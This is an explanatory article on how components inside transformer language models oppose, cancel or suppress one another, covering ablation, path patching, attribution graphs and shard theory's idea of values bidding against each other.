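# Competing and mutually suppressing circuits inside language models

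## How parts of a language model can oppose one another

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computation inside such networks, have found components that push a model's prediction in incompatible directions, and some that weaken or cancel the effects of others. These findings help explain, for instance, why a model can repeat a falsehood from its prompt even when it has learned the truth. They are also relevant to shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained systems acquire values, in which many learned influences favour or oppose possible actions.

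A phrase like "competing circuits" can mean that two parts of a model push the output in opposite directions, that one part inhibits another, or it can suggest that the parts are values. Evidence that two parts push in opposite directions does not establish that one inhibits the other, and a part that inhibits something need not be a value. For example, few people would use the word "value" for a mechanism that keeps a model from repeating a word.

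### From prompt to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that contradict what a model has learned about the world, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with "Apple", which is true, or "Google", which the prompt has just stated.

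The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing of its own. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it.

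Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the final "by" in the iPhone prompt, a head might put most of its weight on the position of "Google" and add a vector at "by" that favours "Google" as the next word. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, and the heads within a layer run in parallel. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual view that heads mostly route information between positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts, such as the link between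 the iPhone and Apple. This division is rough, and the roles can overlap. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the iPhone-type results on GPT-2 but found that heads were much less specialised in the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields a logit for every token, the score that the model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. If $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add, and $u_w$ is the column for token $w$, then, leaving normalisation aside for the moment,

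$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_l a_l \cdot u_w + \sum_l m_l \cdot u_w$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this sum and splits it further, down to single attention heads and neurons. Each term is a component's direct logit attribution, which is the amount that the component's own output adds to or subtracts from one token's score.

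### Opposition by addition

Suppose the rest of the model gives "Google" a logit of 10. A head in layer 8 adds 4 and the MLP of layer 10 adds −3, so the final logit is 11. The two components oppose each other simply because the model sums their contributions, which have opposite signs.

Ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with an average or baseline value, makes the relation between the head and the MLP clearer. If the MLP writes −3 whether or not the head is present, removing the head lowers the logit from 11 to 7, removing the MLP raises it from 11 to 14, and removing both leaves it at 10. In each case, the head adds 4 and the MLP subtracts 3 whenever they are present. They are opposed in the strict sense because they push the output in opposite directions and neither changes what the other does.

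Suppression is a stronger relation than opposition. One component acts against another, either by lowering its activity or by cancelling what it wrote. Suppose the MLP writes −3 only because it has read the head's vector in the residual stream. Removing the head then removes both terms, and the logit goes from 11 to 10, instead of to 7 as it would if the MLP wrote −3 regardless. The two cases look identical when nothing is ablated, so a list of positive and negative contributions cannot show whether one component suppresses another. The literature uses "suppression" more loosely. Ortu and colleagues subtract the logit that a block of the model adds for the true token from the one it adds for the false token, and they interpret a negative result as suppression of the counterfactual mechanism. Under the stricter definition, that measurement shows only opposition.

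*Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones when the contributions of all heads are added together. Some components also seem to cancel information already in the stream, though this isn't always competition over the answer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads read information from the stream and write its negative. They suggest that this may be a kind of memory management, since the stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that share it and old content takes up room. A component that erases "Google" from the stream may therefore be making room for other information.

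The choice of what replaces a component's output matters in any ablation. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish setting the output to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, and replacing it with the output from one other prompt ("resampling"). Setting the output to zero can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and the resulting damage is then little evidence of what the component normally does.

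### The softmax makes tokens rivals

To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(w)}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}(v)}}$$

The softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. If "Apple" has a logit of 15 and "Google" has a logit of 16, and all other tokens are ignored, "Apple" has a probability of 27%. If a component then adds 2 to the logit of "Google" and nothing to that of "Apple", the probability of "Apple" drops to 5%, although its logit is still 15 and no part of the model has acted on the mechanism that recalls Apple. An experimenter who tracked only probabilities could easily mistake this for inhibition.

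Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute zero. A component that raises the logit for "Apple" by 2 has the same effect on the output as one that lowers every other logit by 2. Whether a component "promotes Apple" or "demotes the alternatives" therefore depends partly on where the experimenter sets the zero. Researchers usually handle this by reporting the difference between two logits, or by shifting the logits so that their average is zero. However, a logit difference does not show which of the two logits changed.

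Attention heads also contain a softmax. A head's weights over the positions it can attend to sum to 1, so if an earlier component makes the position of "Google" a better match for the head's query, every other position loses weight in that head. This competition happens before the one between output tokens and can change what information later layers receive.

### Normalisation couples everything to everything

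Before each component reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalisation deserves more attention in the study of which components inhibit which than introductory accounts tend to give it. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the final logit as a linear function of the summed layer outputs, and Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity.

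If the stream holds only a vector of length 3 in the direction that raises "Apple", dividing by the length gives that vector a weight of 1. Now another component adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, carrying something irrelevant such as the sentence's grammar. By Pythagoras, the stream now has length 5, so after the division the "Apple" part has a weight of only 3/5. The grammar component has cut the weight of the Apple component by 40% without reading it or writing anything in the opposite direction.

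This rescaling cuts every contribution by the same factor, so at the final step (fixed bias terms aside) it can narrow the gap between the scores for "Apple" and "Google" but cannot reverse it. In earlier layers, the rescaled vector feeds into nonlinear functions, so the effects are harder to bound. Throughout the network, a contribution's effect depends on its size relative to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tracked that ratio in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it falls sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers.

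Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to ablations. They were studying self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and partly undo its effect. It turned out that normalisation alone can produce some of it. Let $S$ be the factor by which the final normalisation divides before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and let $\Delta D$ be the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. When nothing but the final normalisation responds,

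$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If a logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, then rescaling the logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so more than half of the loss disappears without any backup component. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 in about 91% of cases when the head's output was resampled and in every case when it was set to zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. This effect can be mistaken for inhibition, because removing one component makes all the others count for more, as would happen if that component had been suppressing them.

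In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in the usual shortcut for computing a head's direct logit attribution, which assumes that the scaling factor would stay the same if the head were removed. In the smallest GPT-2, the shortcut's estimates differed from the true direct effects by about 49% of their average size. The team then removed normalisation from GPT-2 models one block at a time, with some further training after each removal. The error dropped to zero, and the models predicted text nearly as well as before. The coupling that normalisation creates is therefore not essential to language modelling, at least at GPT-2's scale, and the modified models are useful for checking whether an apparent case of suppression persists without it.

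### Computation runs one way

A head or MLP in layer 8 can use only what earlier layers have written at its own token position and the positions before it, except that in most designs the MLP also receives the output of the heads in its own layer. A later layer therefore cannot change what an earlier layer did during the same pass through the network, and two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other. If an early MLP writes a vector that promotes "Apple", a late head can cancel that vector or interfere with later components that would have used it, but it cannot make the MLP less active.

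In a classic winner-take-all network, units inhibit each other through loops until only one remains active. A transformer has no such loops within one pass, so two individual components cannot suppress each other. Mutual suppression, where each of two mechanisms lowers the other's activity, is still possible if both mechanisms span several layers. For example, an early part of the "Apple" mechanism could inhibit a late part of the "Google" mechanism, while an early part of the "Google" mechanism inhibits a late part of the "Apple" mechanism. Anyone who claims mutual suppression in a transformer therefore needs to explain both paths.

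Late layers can influence early ones only through the generated text. Once the model has produced "Google", that token joins the input, and the first layer receives it on the next pass. The token records which word the model chose but not how close the choice was, so it carries no trace of a near tie between "Apple" and "Google". Later positions can also attend to activations computed at earlier positions, but a head in layer 5 has access only to what layers 1 to 4 wrote there.

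### Features, circuits and steering

Heads and whole MLP layers each perform many unrelated functions, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so much of the research works with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as "the company Apple" or "this statement is false". Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or weakening the feature change the behaviour associated with the concept. They warn that a direction that meets this requirement may be only one of several ways the model represents the same concept.

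The standard causal test is steering, or adding a direction to the activations to strengthen what it represents, or subtracting it to weaken it. Subtracting a "Google" direction at the last position of the iPhone prompt will probably make "Apple" more likely. This would happen even if the two had never interacted inside the model, because the softmax makes the output probabilities sum to one, so lowering one raises the others.

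Finding features by hand is slow, and a model may encode far more of them than its stream has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. A transcoder is instead trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that its features replace the layer's computation rather than describe activations at a single point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

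With features as units, researchers can draw circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, one feature's direct influence on another is the activity of the source multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of these influences. Suppose a "the prompt redefines this" feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of −0.6 onto an "Apple made this" feature, so that it contributes −3. If the other inputs add up to +2, the total is −1 and the "Apple made this" feature stays inactive. The arithmetic resembles that of the head and the MLP, but here the −3 changes what another part of the model does instead of adding to a logit. A negative weight between features is therefore a candidate for suppression in the full sense.

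An inhibitory edge in an attribution graph is only a candidate, because the graph describes a substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. For the graph of a single prompt, they add correction terms that restore the exact output, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values. Fixing these values keeps the influences additive, but it also leaves out any inhibition that works by changing where a head attends.

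## What it would mean for values to bid against each other

The idea that values bid against each other comes from an essay by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, "The shard theory of human values" (2022). The essay is about people, whose brains Pope and Turner treat as learning systems much like artificial neural networks. They ask how a few simple rewards could give rise to the many things people care about, and propose that values are shards, learned influences on decisions that are each active in particular contexts.

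One of their examples is a baby who comes to like juice. When juice happens to reach the baby's mouth, the taste of sugar triggers innate reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the computations that were active just before the reward, such as one that moved a hand toward a pouch. Those computations become more likely to run the next time a pouch is in view, and after many rewards they form a "juice-shard". CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, applies the same account to friendship. If telling a joke makes a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and a "friendship-shard" later inclines the person to spend time with that friend.

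David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggested that the brain might do this strengthening crudely, by reinforcing every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. This would also reinforce random twitches, but they would not keep gaining strength because they do not reliably precede sugar. Crying might keep gaining strength if it brings a lollipop within reach, and then the crying and the reaching can join into one larger shard. In this account, reward shapes shards without becoming their goal, and Pope compared reward to a chisel in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023).

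### What "bidding" meant

Once a baby can predict the results of its actions, several shards may favour different plans, but the baby still has to end up with one coherent plan. Pope and Turner found it "useful to view this integrative process as a kind of 'bidding'". Their literal claim was that an active juice-shard fires in ways that, in the past, made the baby more likely to carry out plans that led to juice. They proposed calling this bidding for plans that involve juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. The theory does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the brain combines the bids.

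The simplest rule that fits the description is a weighted sum. Let $g_i(c)$ be how active shard $i$ is in context $c$, and let $b_i(a)$ be how far it favours plan $a$, with a negative number if it opposes the plan. Each plan then gets a total,

$$S(a) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, b_i(a)$$

and the plan with the highest total wins. Suppose a juice-shard has an activity of 3 and a toy-shard has an activity of 2, and each contributes +1 to its own plan and −1 to the other. Reaching for the pouch gets 3 − 2 = 1, playing with the toy gets 2 − 3 = −1, and the baby reaches for the pouch. If someone hides the pouch and the juice-shard's activity falls to 1, the totals swap and the baby keeps playing.

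In this example, the shards oppose each other by bidding against each other's plans, but neither changes how active the other is. To suppress the juice-shard, the toy-shard would have to lower its activity. If it cut that activity from 3 to 1 while the pouch was in plain view, the baby would keep playing, just as if someone had hidden the pouch. An observer who saw only the baby's choices could not tell the two cases apart. Pope and Turner's wording about bids requires only that the bids be summed.

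Pope's later examples are closer to suppression. On AXRP, Pope described human values as more like "negotiated coalitions" than a single final objective, and discussed people who hide Oreos from themselves. Hiding them makes sense if the shard that favours Oreos is strong only when one is in sight, while the shards that favour fitness are active during more abstract thought and can keep the Oreos out of sight. Someone who assigned fixed utilities to Oreos and fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to hide anything. Udell gives a similar account of people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

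In both stories, some values keep another inactive, but only through the outside world. A language model has a comparable route through the text it generates. Suppression within a single pass through the network would need a path from one mechanism to another, which neither story describes.

Udell also suggests that large shards may be intelligent enough to treat as players in a negotiation game, although small ones are little more than a trigger and a fixed response. Pope once expected shards to make every beneficial trade with each other, so that the whole would act as if it had a single utility function. He later came to think this would take far too much computation, because the shards would have to predict all the contexts they might meet. Bidding does not require shards that can negotiate.

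### Are networks modular enough?

Values can bid against each other only if a network has parts distinct enough to make separate bids. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge (2023) worked out a concrete version of how shards might compete inside a network. Training would build several loosely connected subnetworks, each producing a behaviour that had earned reward in the past. Each subnetwork would become active to the extent that the present situation resembled those in which it had earned reward, and the subnetworks would then compete through a normalising function such as the softmax. Millidge found coalitions harder to explain, but guessed that the early parts of one circuit might excite another circuit, so that the two became active together.

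This version doesn't require the subnetworks to inhibit each other either. In a softmax, raising one option's score lowers the probability of the others, whatever produced the scores, so two subnetworks could compete in Millidge's sense without being connected.

Millidge also described two ways in which a network might lack such shards. It might first infer which single action the situation calls for, then translate it into movements. Different parts of the network could still represent conflicting interpretations of the situation, but none would promote a competing action. Or the whole network might be "one big circuit", in which each reward adjusts weights everywhere and so slightly changes the probability of every action.

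The evidence at the time was mixed. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah had studied in detail, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and higher features tend to depend on many lower ones. This looked to Millidge more like one big circuit than several independent ones. Transformers seemed more promising for shard theory. Researchers had isolated circuits for particular tasks, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, and components may stay independent more easily when they add their outputs to a shared stream. But Millidge cautioned that researchers understood transformers' representations much less well than InceptionV1's. Millidge also knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large networks that had learned from rewards. Turner and colleagues later studied the internals of a maze-solving network.

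One reply to Millidge proposed that shards do not always compete directly over outputs. A reflexive shard, such as one for licking a lollipop, might bid for an action, while other shards bid for control of a local optimiser, which then produces whatever output scores best with all of them. If that is right, shards will be harder to find, because a researcher who measured only what each component adds to the final scores would miss any bid that first passed through a planning process.

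More recent work leaves the question open. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of interpretability findings, concludes that no single type of mechanism accounts for these models' cognition. We would expect a mixture of mechanisms if a model contained shards, but also if it had many skills and no values. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) covers a method that treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and splits it into components, without assuming that heads or layers are the natural parts. If the method works on large models, researchers could check whether the components that make an action more likely are also the ones that reward training changed.

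### Six tests

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked whether sharding is a way to describe neural networks in terms people can understand or a claim about what kind of network one has, since some networks aren't very "shard-like". Pope makes a related complaint about utility functions. One can describe anything, even a brick, as maximising some utility function, so we learn almost nothing from the description. Researchers can also rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimises an "energy function" and get identical outputs, but they learn no more about the network's preferences from that function than from the weights. Shard theory is open to the same objection, because if every influence on an output counts as a bid, then every network contains bidding.

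The claim that values bid against each other is informative about language models only if it could be false of some model. Suppose a user asks a chat model which common medicines are dangerous together, and its response seems to show a conflict between answering helpfully and refusing out of caution. The six tests below distinguish competing values from simpler explanations of the same behaviour. Tests 2 and 3 apply to the stronger claim that values suppress each other, which goes beyond Pope and Turner's account of bidding.

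1. Several mechanisms push toward incompatible outputs. A model that answers some medical questions and refuses others may contain only one policy with a conditional rule, such as "refuse if the question mentions an overdose". Its behaviour would vary with the context, but no two mechanisms would ever favour different replies to the same prompt. Both pushes therefore have to be present on a single prompt.

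2. At least one mechanism inhibits another. Otherwise plain summation is enough, as it was for the baby choosing between juice and a toy. The two mechanisms could still be values, and they would still be bidding in Pope and Turner's sense, but neither would be suppressing the other.

3. The inhibition runs both ways. Inhibition in one direction fits a default with an exception. The model might refuse all questions about drug combinations unless a feature for "the user is a pharmacist" switches the refusal off. However strong the refusal mechanism is, it then has no way to weaken the pharmacist feature. With mutual suppression, strengthening the refusal mechanism would also make whatever opposes it less active.

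4. The strength of each push depends on the context and settles the outcome. A shard is active in some contexts and not in others, so a mechanism that pushes equally hard on every prompt is only a fixed bias. The pushes also have to make the decision. A model with one policy and a conditional rule could choose to refuse at an early layer, and the strong push toward refusal in later layers would then be a result of that choice. To check this, researchers can change the strength of one push and leave the prompt alone. If relative strength settles the outcome, the reply should flip at about the point where the other push becomes the stronger one.

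5. The mechanisms stand for outcomes or goals, not for tokens or formats. A component that lowers the score of any word the model is about to repeat can oppose other components, inhibit them and vary with the context, all without representing a goal. Calibration of predictions would explain it better. Suppose only two words are possible and one of them is right 80% of the time. A model that gives that word a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.93 (using natural logarithms), against 0.50 for a model that gives it 80%, so training favours components that reduce overconfidence. A mechanism that represents avoiding harm should behave differently. It should respond to the same danger in a paraphrase or in another language, and it should favour any reply that avoids the harm, whether that is a refusal, a warning or advice to call a pharmacist.

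6. Training by reinforcement formed the mechanisms. Chat models first learn to predict text, and usually learn from rewards only afterwards. The text includes both careful doctors and careless forum posts, so a model could acquire a push toward caution and a push toward answering before it received any reward. In that case imitation would be the better explanation, with each push reflecting how a certain kind of writer would continue. Udell treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning, and under that definition nearly any mechanism a language model learns would pass. The test is useful only if "reinforcement" means training on rewards. Researchers can then compare the same model before and after that stage. A mechanism that already existed and grew stronger would count in favour of shard theory, because the theory holds that reward strengthens computations that are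 already running. A mechanism that stayed the same would count against it.

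## How inhibition between components is detected

Two components can oppose each other without interacting, so to find evidence that one inhibits the other, researchers have to compare what the second does with and without the first. They make this comparison in several ways, and an invented example helps show what each can establish.

Let component C copy a token from the prompt, and let component S work against it. Write $f(c,s)$ for the logit difference between the copied token and its main rival, where $c$ and $s$ are 1 if the component is present and 0 if an experimenter has ablated it. The interaction term is

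$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

$I$ can be written as $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, which is the effect of C when S is present minus the effect of C when S is absent. If the two effects are equal, $I$ is 0.

In plain opposition, C writes 4 and S writes −3, regardless of what the other does. The four values, in the order of the formula, are 1, 4, −3 and 0, so the interaction is 0. If S instead writes −3 only when C has written something to cancel, S writes nothing when C is ablated. The values are then 1, 4, 0 and 0, and the interaction is −3. Ablating C alone now changes the output by only 1, although C wrote 4, so ranking components by single ablations would make C look unimportant.

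S might instead write nothing to the final output and reduce C's own output from 4 to 1. The final output is again 1 with both components intact, 4 without S, and 0 without C or without both, so measuring only the final output cannot distinguish cancellation from lowered activity. The experimenter has to compare C's own output with and without S. If it rises from 1 to 4 when S is removed, S was lowering it, and if it stays at 4, S was cancelling it.

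Mutual suppression is even harder to detect. Suppose component C alone writes 4 and component S alone writes −3, but together they weaken each other, so that C writes 2 and S writes −1. The total is 1, which is also what plain opposition would give (4 − 3), so measuring the total with both components, each one alone, and neither can't distinguish the two cases.

| Case | C writes | S writes | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Interaction | C writes once S is removed |
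|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opposition | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cancellation | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Lowered activity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Mutual suppression | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The sign of the interaction can also be misleading. If two redundant components can each produce a logit difference of 4 alone, the difference is 4 with either or both active and 0 with neither. The interaction is then −4, even though neither component suppresses the other. Suppression can also produce a positive interaction. If S shuts off a component that would have written −3, the interaction is +3. This is disinhibition, in which one component promotes an answer by inhibiting another that suppresses it.

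### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the cheapest method, since it needs one run of the model and no ablation. For the difference between the logits of tokens $t$ and $t'$, with the scale $\sigma$ of the final normalisation included and its learned weights folded into the unembedding columns, the attribution of a component that writes $c_k$ is

$$D_k = \frac{c_k}{\sigma} \cdot (u_t - u_{t'})$$

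In the example, this gives 4 for C and −3 for S under both plain opposition and cancellation. Under lowered activity, it gives 1 for C and 0 for S, so C looks like a weak copier and S looks irrelevant.

Inhibition can also remove most of a contribution and still leave it positive. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found this in a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", a model should predict "Bob", and some heads work against the repeated name. The researchers extended direct logit attribution from components back to input tokens in the smallest GPT-2. The second mention of the repeated name supplied 7.3% of the positive credit for predicting that name again. In control prompts where no name repeats, the name in the same place supplied 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself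 and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The repeated name had therefore lost all of the advantage that copying normally gives. The same comparison showed that some components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated.

### Reading the weights

The possible connections between components can be found from a model's weights, without running a prompt. If one component writes a direction $d$ into the residual stream and a later one reads a direction $e$, the strength of the connection between them is the dot product $d \cdot e$, called a virtual weight. When an attention head carries the vector from one position to another, the strength also depends on the head's value and output matrices and becomes $d\,W_V W_O\,e$, where $d$ is a row vector and $e$ is a column vector.

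Because computation runs one way, the order of two single components rules out one form of inhibition without any experiment. If S comes before C, it can lower C's activity but can't cancel C's output, and the evidence for this is a negative product between what S writes and what C reads. If S comes after C, it can only cancel C's output, so it has to respond to what C wrote and lower the same token's logit.

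A large negative weight is still weak evidence of inhibition, because it may be interference, a side effect of fitting very many connections into a residual stream with few dimensions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other paths usually outweigh it.

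To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of magnitudes, so a weight's size was a poor way to tell them apart.

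Some negative weights did affect which tokens activated a feature. For example, one feature responds strongly to newlines inside blocks of code. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar input through attention, but the other whitespace tokens also have strongly negative direct weights onto the feature, so they need far more attention input to activate it. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive weights would have focused on token positions, even though their effects through two routes into the feature nearly cancel. Inhibition can therefore be visible in the weights, but identifying which negative weights matter requires measurement on real text.

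### Path patching

Path patching tests one connection at a time, such as the one from component C to component S. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as one where no name repeats, and stores the activations from both. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, but gives S the output that C produced on the counterfactual prompt. Every other component still receives C's original output.

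Path patching tests for inhibition by changing the signal along a chosen connection between components. For example, component C might add 4 to an output while component S subtracts 3, leaving 1. If S reads C's signal and cancels it, removing that signal from S's input eliminates the −3, and the output rises from 1 to 4. If S subtracts 3 regardless of what C does, the same patch changes nothing. In a third case, S lowers C's activity, so that C itself contributes only 1. Removing S's signal from C's input then raises C's output from 1 to 4. Path patching is therefore the natural test of mutual suppression between mechanisms that each span several layers, because researchers can cut the paths in one direction and then the other.

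To test a claim about the connection from component C to component S, a patch has to change only that connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to evaluate a circuit. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. The looser test inflated the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A result that depends on all of C's outgoing connections provides little evidence about the one from C to S.

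Path patching also misses an inhibitory connection from C when C writes nearly the same vector on the original and counterfactual prompts, because the patch then changes almost nothing.

### Signed edges in attribution graphs

An edge in an attribution graph is the source feature's activity $a_s$ multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An edge's weight adds up every linear route between the two features, through the residual stream and the attention heads. A negative edge is a candidate for suppression only if it ends at another feature. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how an 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Those negative edges show only that the features oppose "football" at the output.

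The graphs include only active features, however, so they are most likely to miss inhibition when it suppresses a feature completely. If negative edges lower a feature's activity from 5 to 2, the feature and its negative inputs remain in the graph, but if they lower it to 0, the feature disappears. Ameisen and colleagues discuss this limitation of their method using the example of features for declining to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognises a name. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would reactivate, which would not require guessing the right pair of prompts.

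Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues weight the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the product $a_j a_i$ is zero on every prompt, so the weighted connection is also zero, however negative $V_{ij}$ is. A filter designed to remove meaningless connections between features that are never active together therefore also removes this inhibitory connection. Turner and colleagues used a counterfactual version of their effectiveness measure for some weights, partly to handle inhibition better.

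The choice of which nodes to display can also hide inhibition. When Ameisen and colleagues calculate a node's influence on the output, they either take the absolute value of each edge, which keeps inhibitory edges but drops their sign, or set negative edges to zero, which ignores them.

Attribution graphs also miss inhibition that redirects a head's attention, because they hold attention weights fixed. Indirect object identification depends on this kind of inhibition. S-inhibition heads change the queries of name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, so that the name mover heads attend less to the repeated name. Chen, Plaat and van Stein traced the inputs of three name mover heads on 100 prompts. S-inhibition heads appeared in every query-side trace, with a median rank of 1 among the upstream heads, and in 48% of key-side traces, with a median rank of 10. An attribution graph would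 show the name being copied but not the heads that redirected the copying.

A graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers check its edges by changing a feature in the original model and measuring the effects downstream. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the effect of an ablation. This is high enough to treat an edge as a serious hypothesis, but the predictions got much worse over many layers, and the researchers again kept attention patterns fixed in their feature interventions.

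### Ablating two components separately and together

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a close real counterpart to C and S. In GPT-2, three name mover heads promote "Bob" in the Alice and Bob prompt, and two "negative" name mover heads suppress names that earlier components have started to copy. Erramilli measured the logit of "Bob" minus that of "Alice" over 128 pairs of names and eight sentence forms, ablating heads by replacing their output with its average.

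Removing the name movers lowered this margin by only 0.304. Removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270, and removing both groups raised it by 0.136. If the effects had been additive, removing both would have raised the margin by 1.966, so the interaction, in terms of $f$, is −1.830. (Erramilli subtracts in the opposite order and so reports it as positive.) The negative heads lower the margin for "Bob" by 2.270 logits when the name movers are present, but by only 0.440 when they are absent. The name movers raise it by 0.304 logits with the negative heads in place and by 2.134 without them, so ablating the name movers alone understates their effect by a factor of seven.

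The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and the negative heads are in layers 10 and 11. Because no negative head is in an earlier layer than a name mover, the negative heads cannot have lowered the name movers' activity, so cancellation is the more likely explanation. The remaining 0.440 is closer to plain opposition to the name movers, though the negative heads may be cancelling what other heads wrote.

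Evidence for an interaction is more convincing if the interaction predicts the results of ablations that weren't used to estimate it. Erramilli ablated 239 combinations of heads and fitted statistical models to part of the data. A model that added the three groups' effects explained 75% of the variance in the held-out combinations, and including an interaction between the name movers and the negative heads raised this to 89%. In a separate test of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a sum of effects explained 98% of the variance, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement. This is consistent with components that act independently but doesn't prove that they do, since the invented case of mutual suppression also has an additive output.

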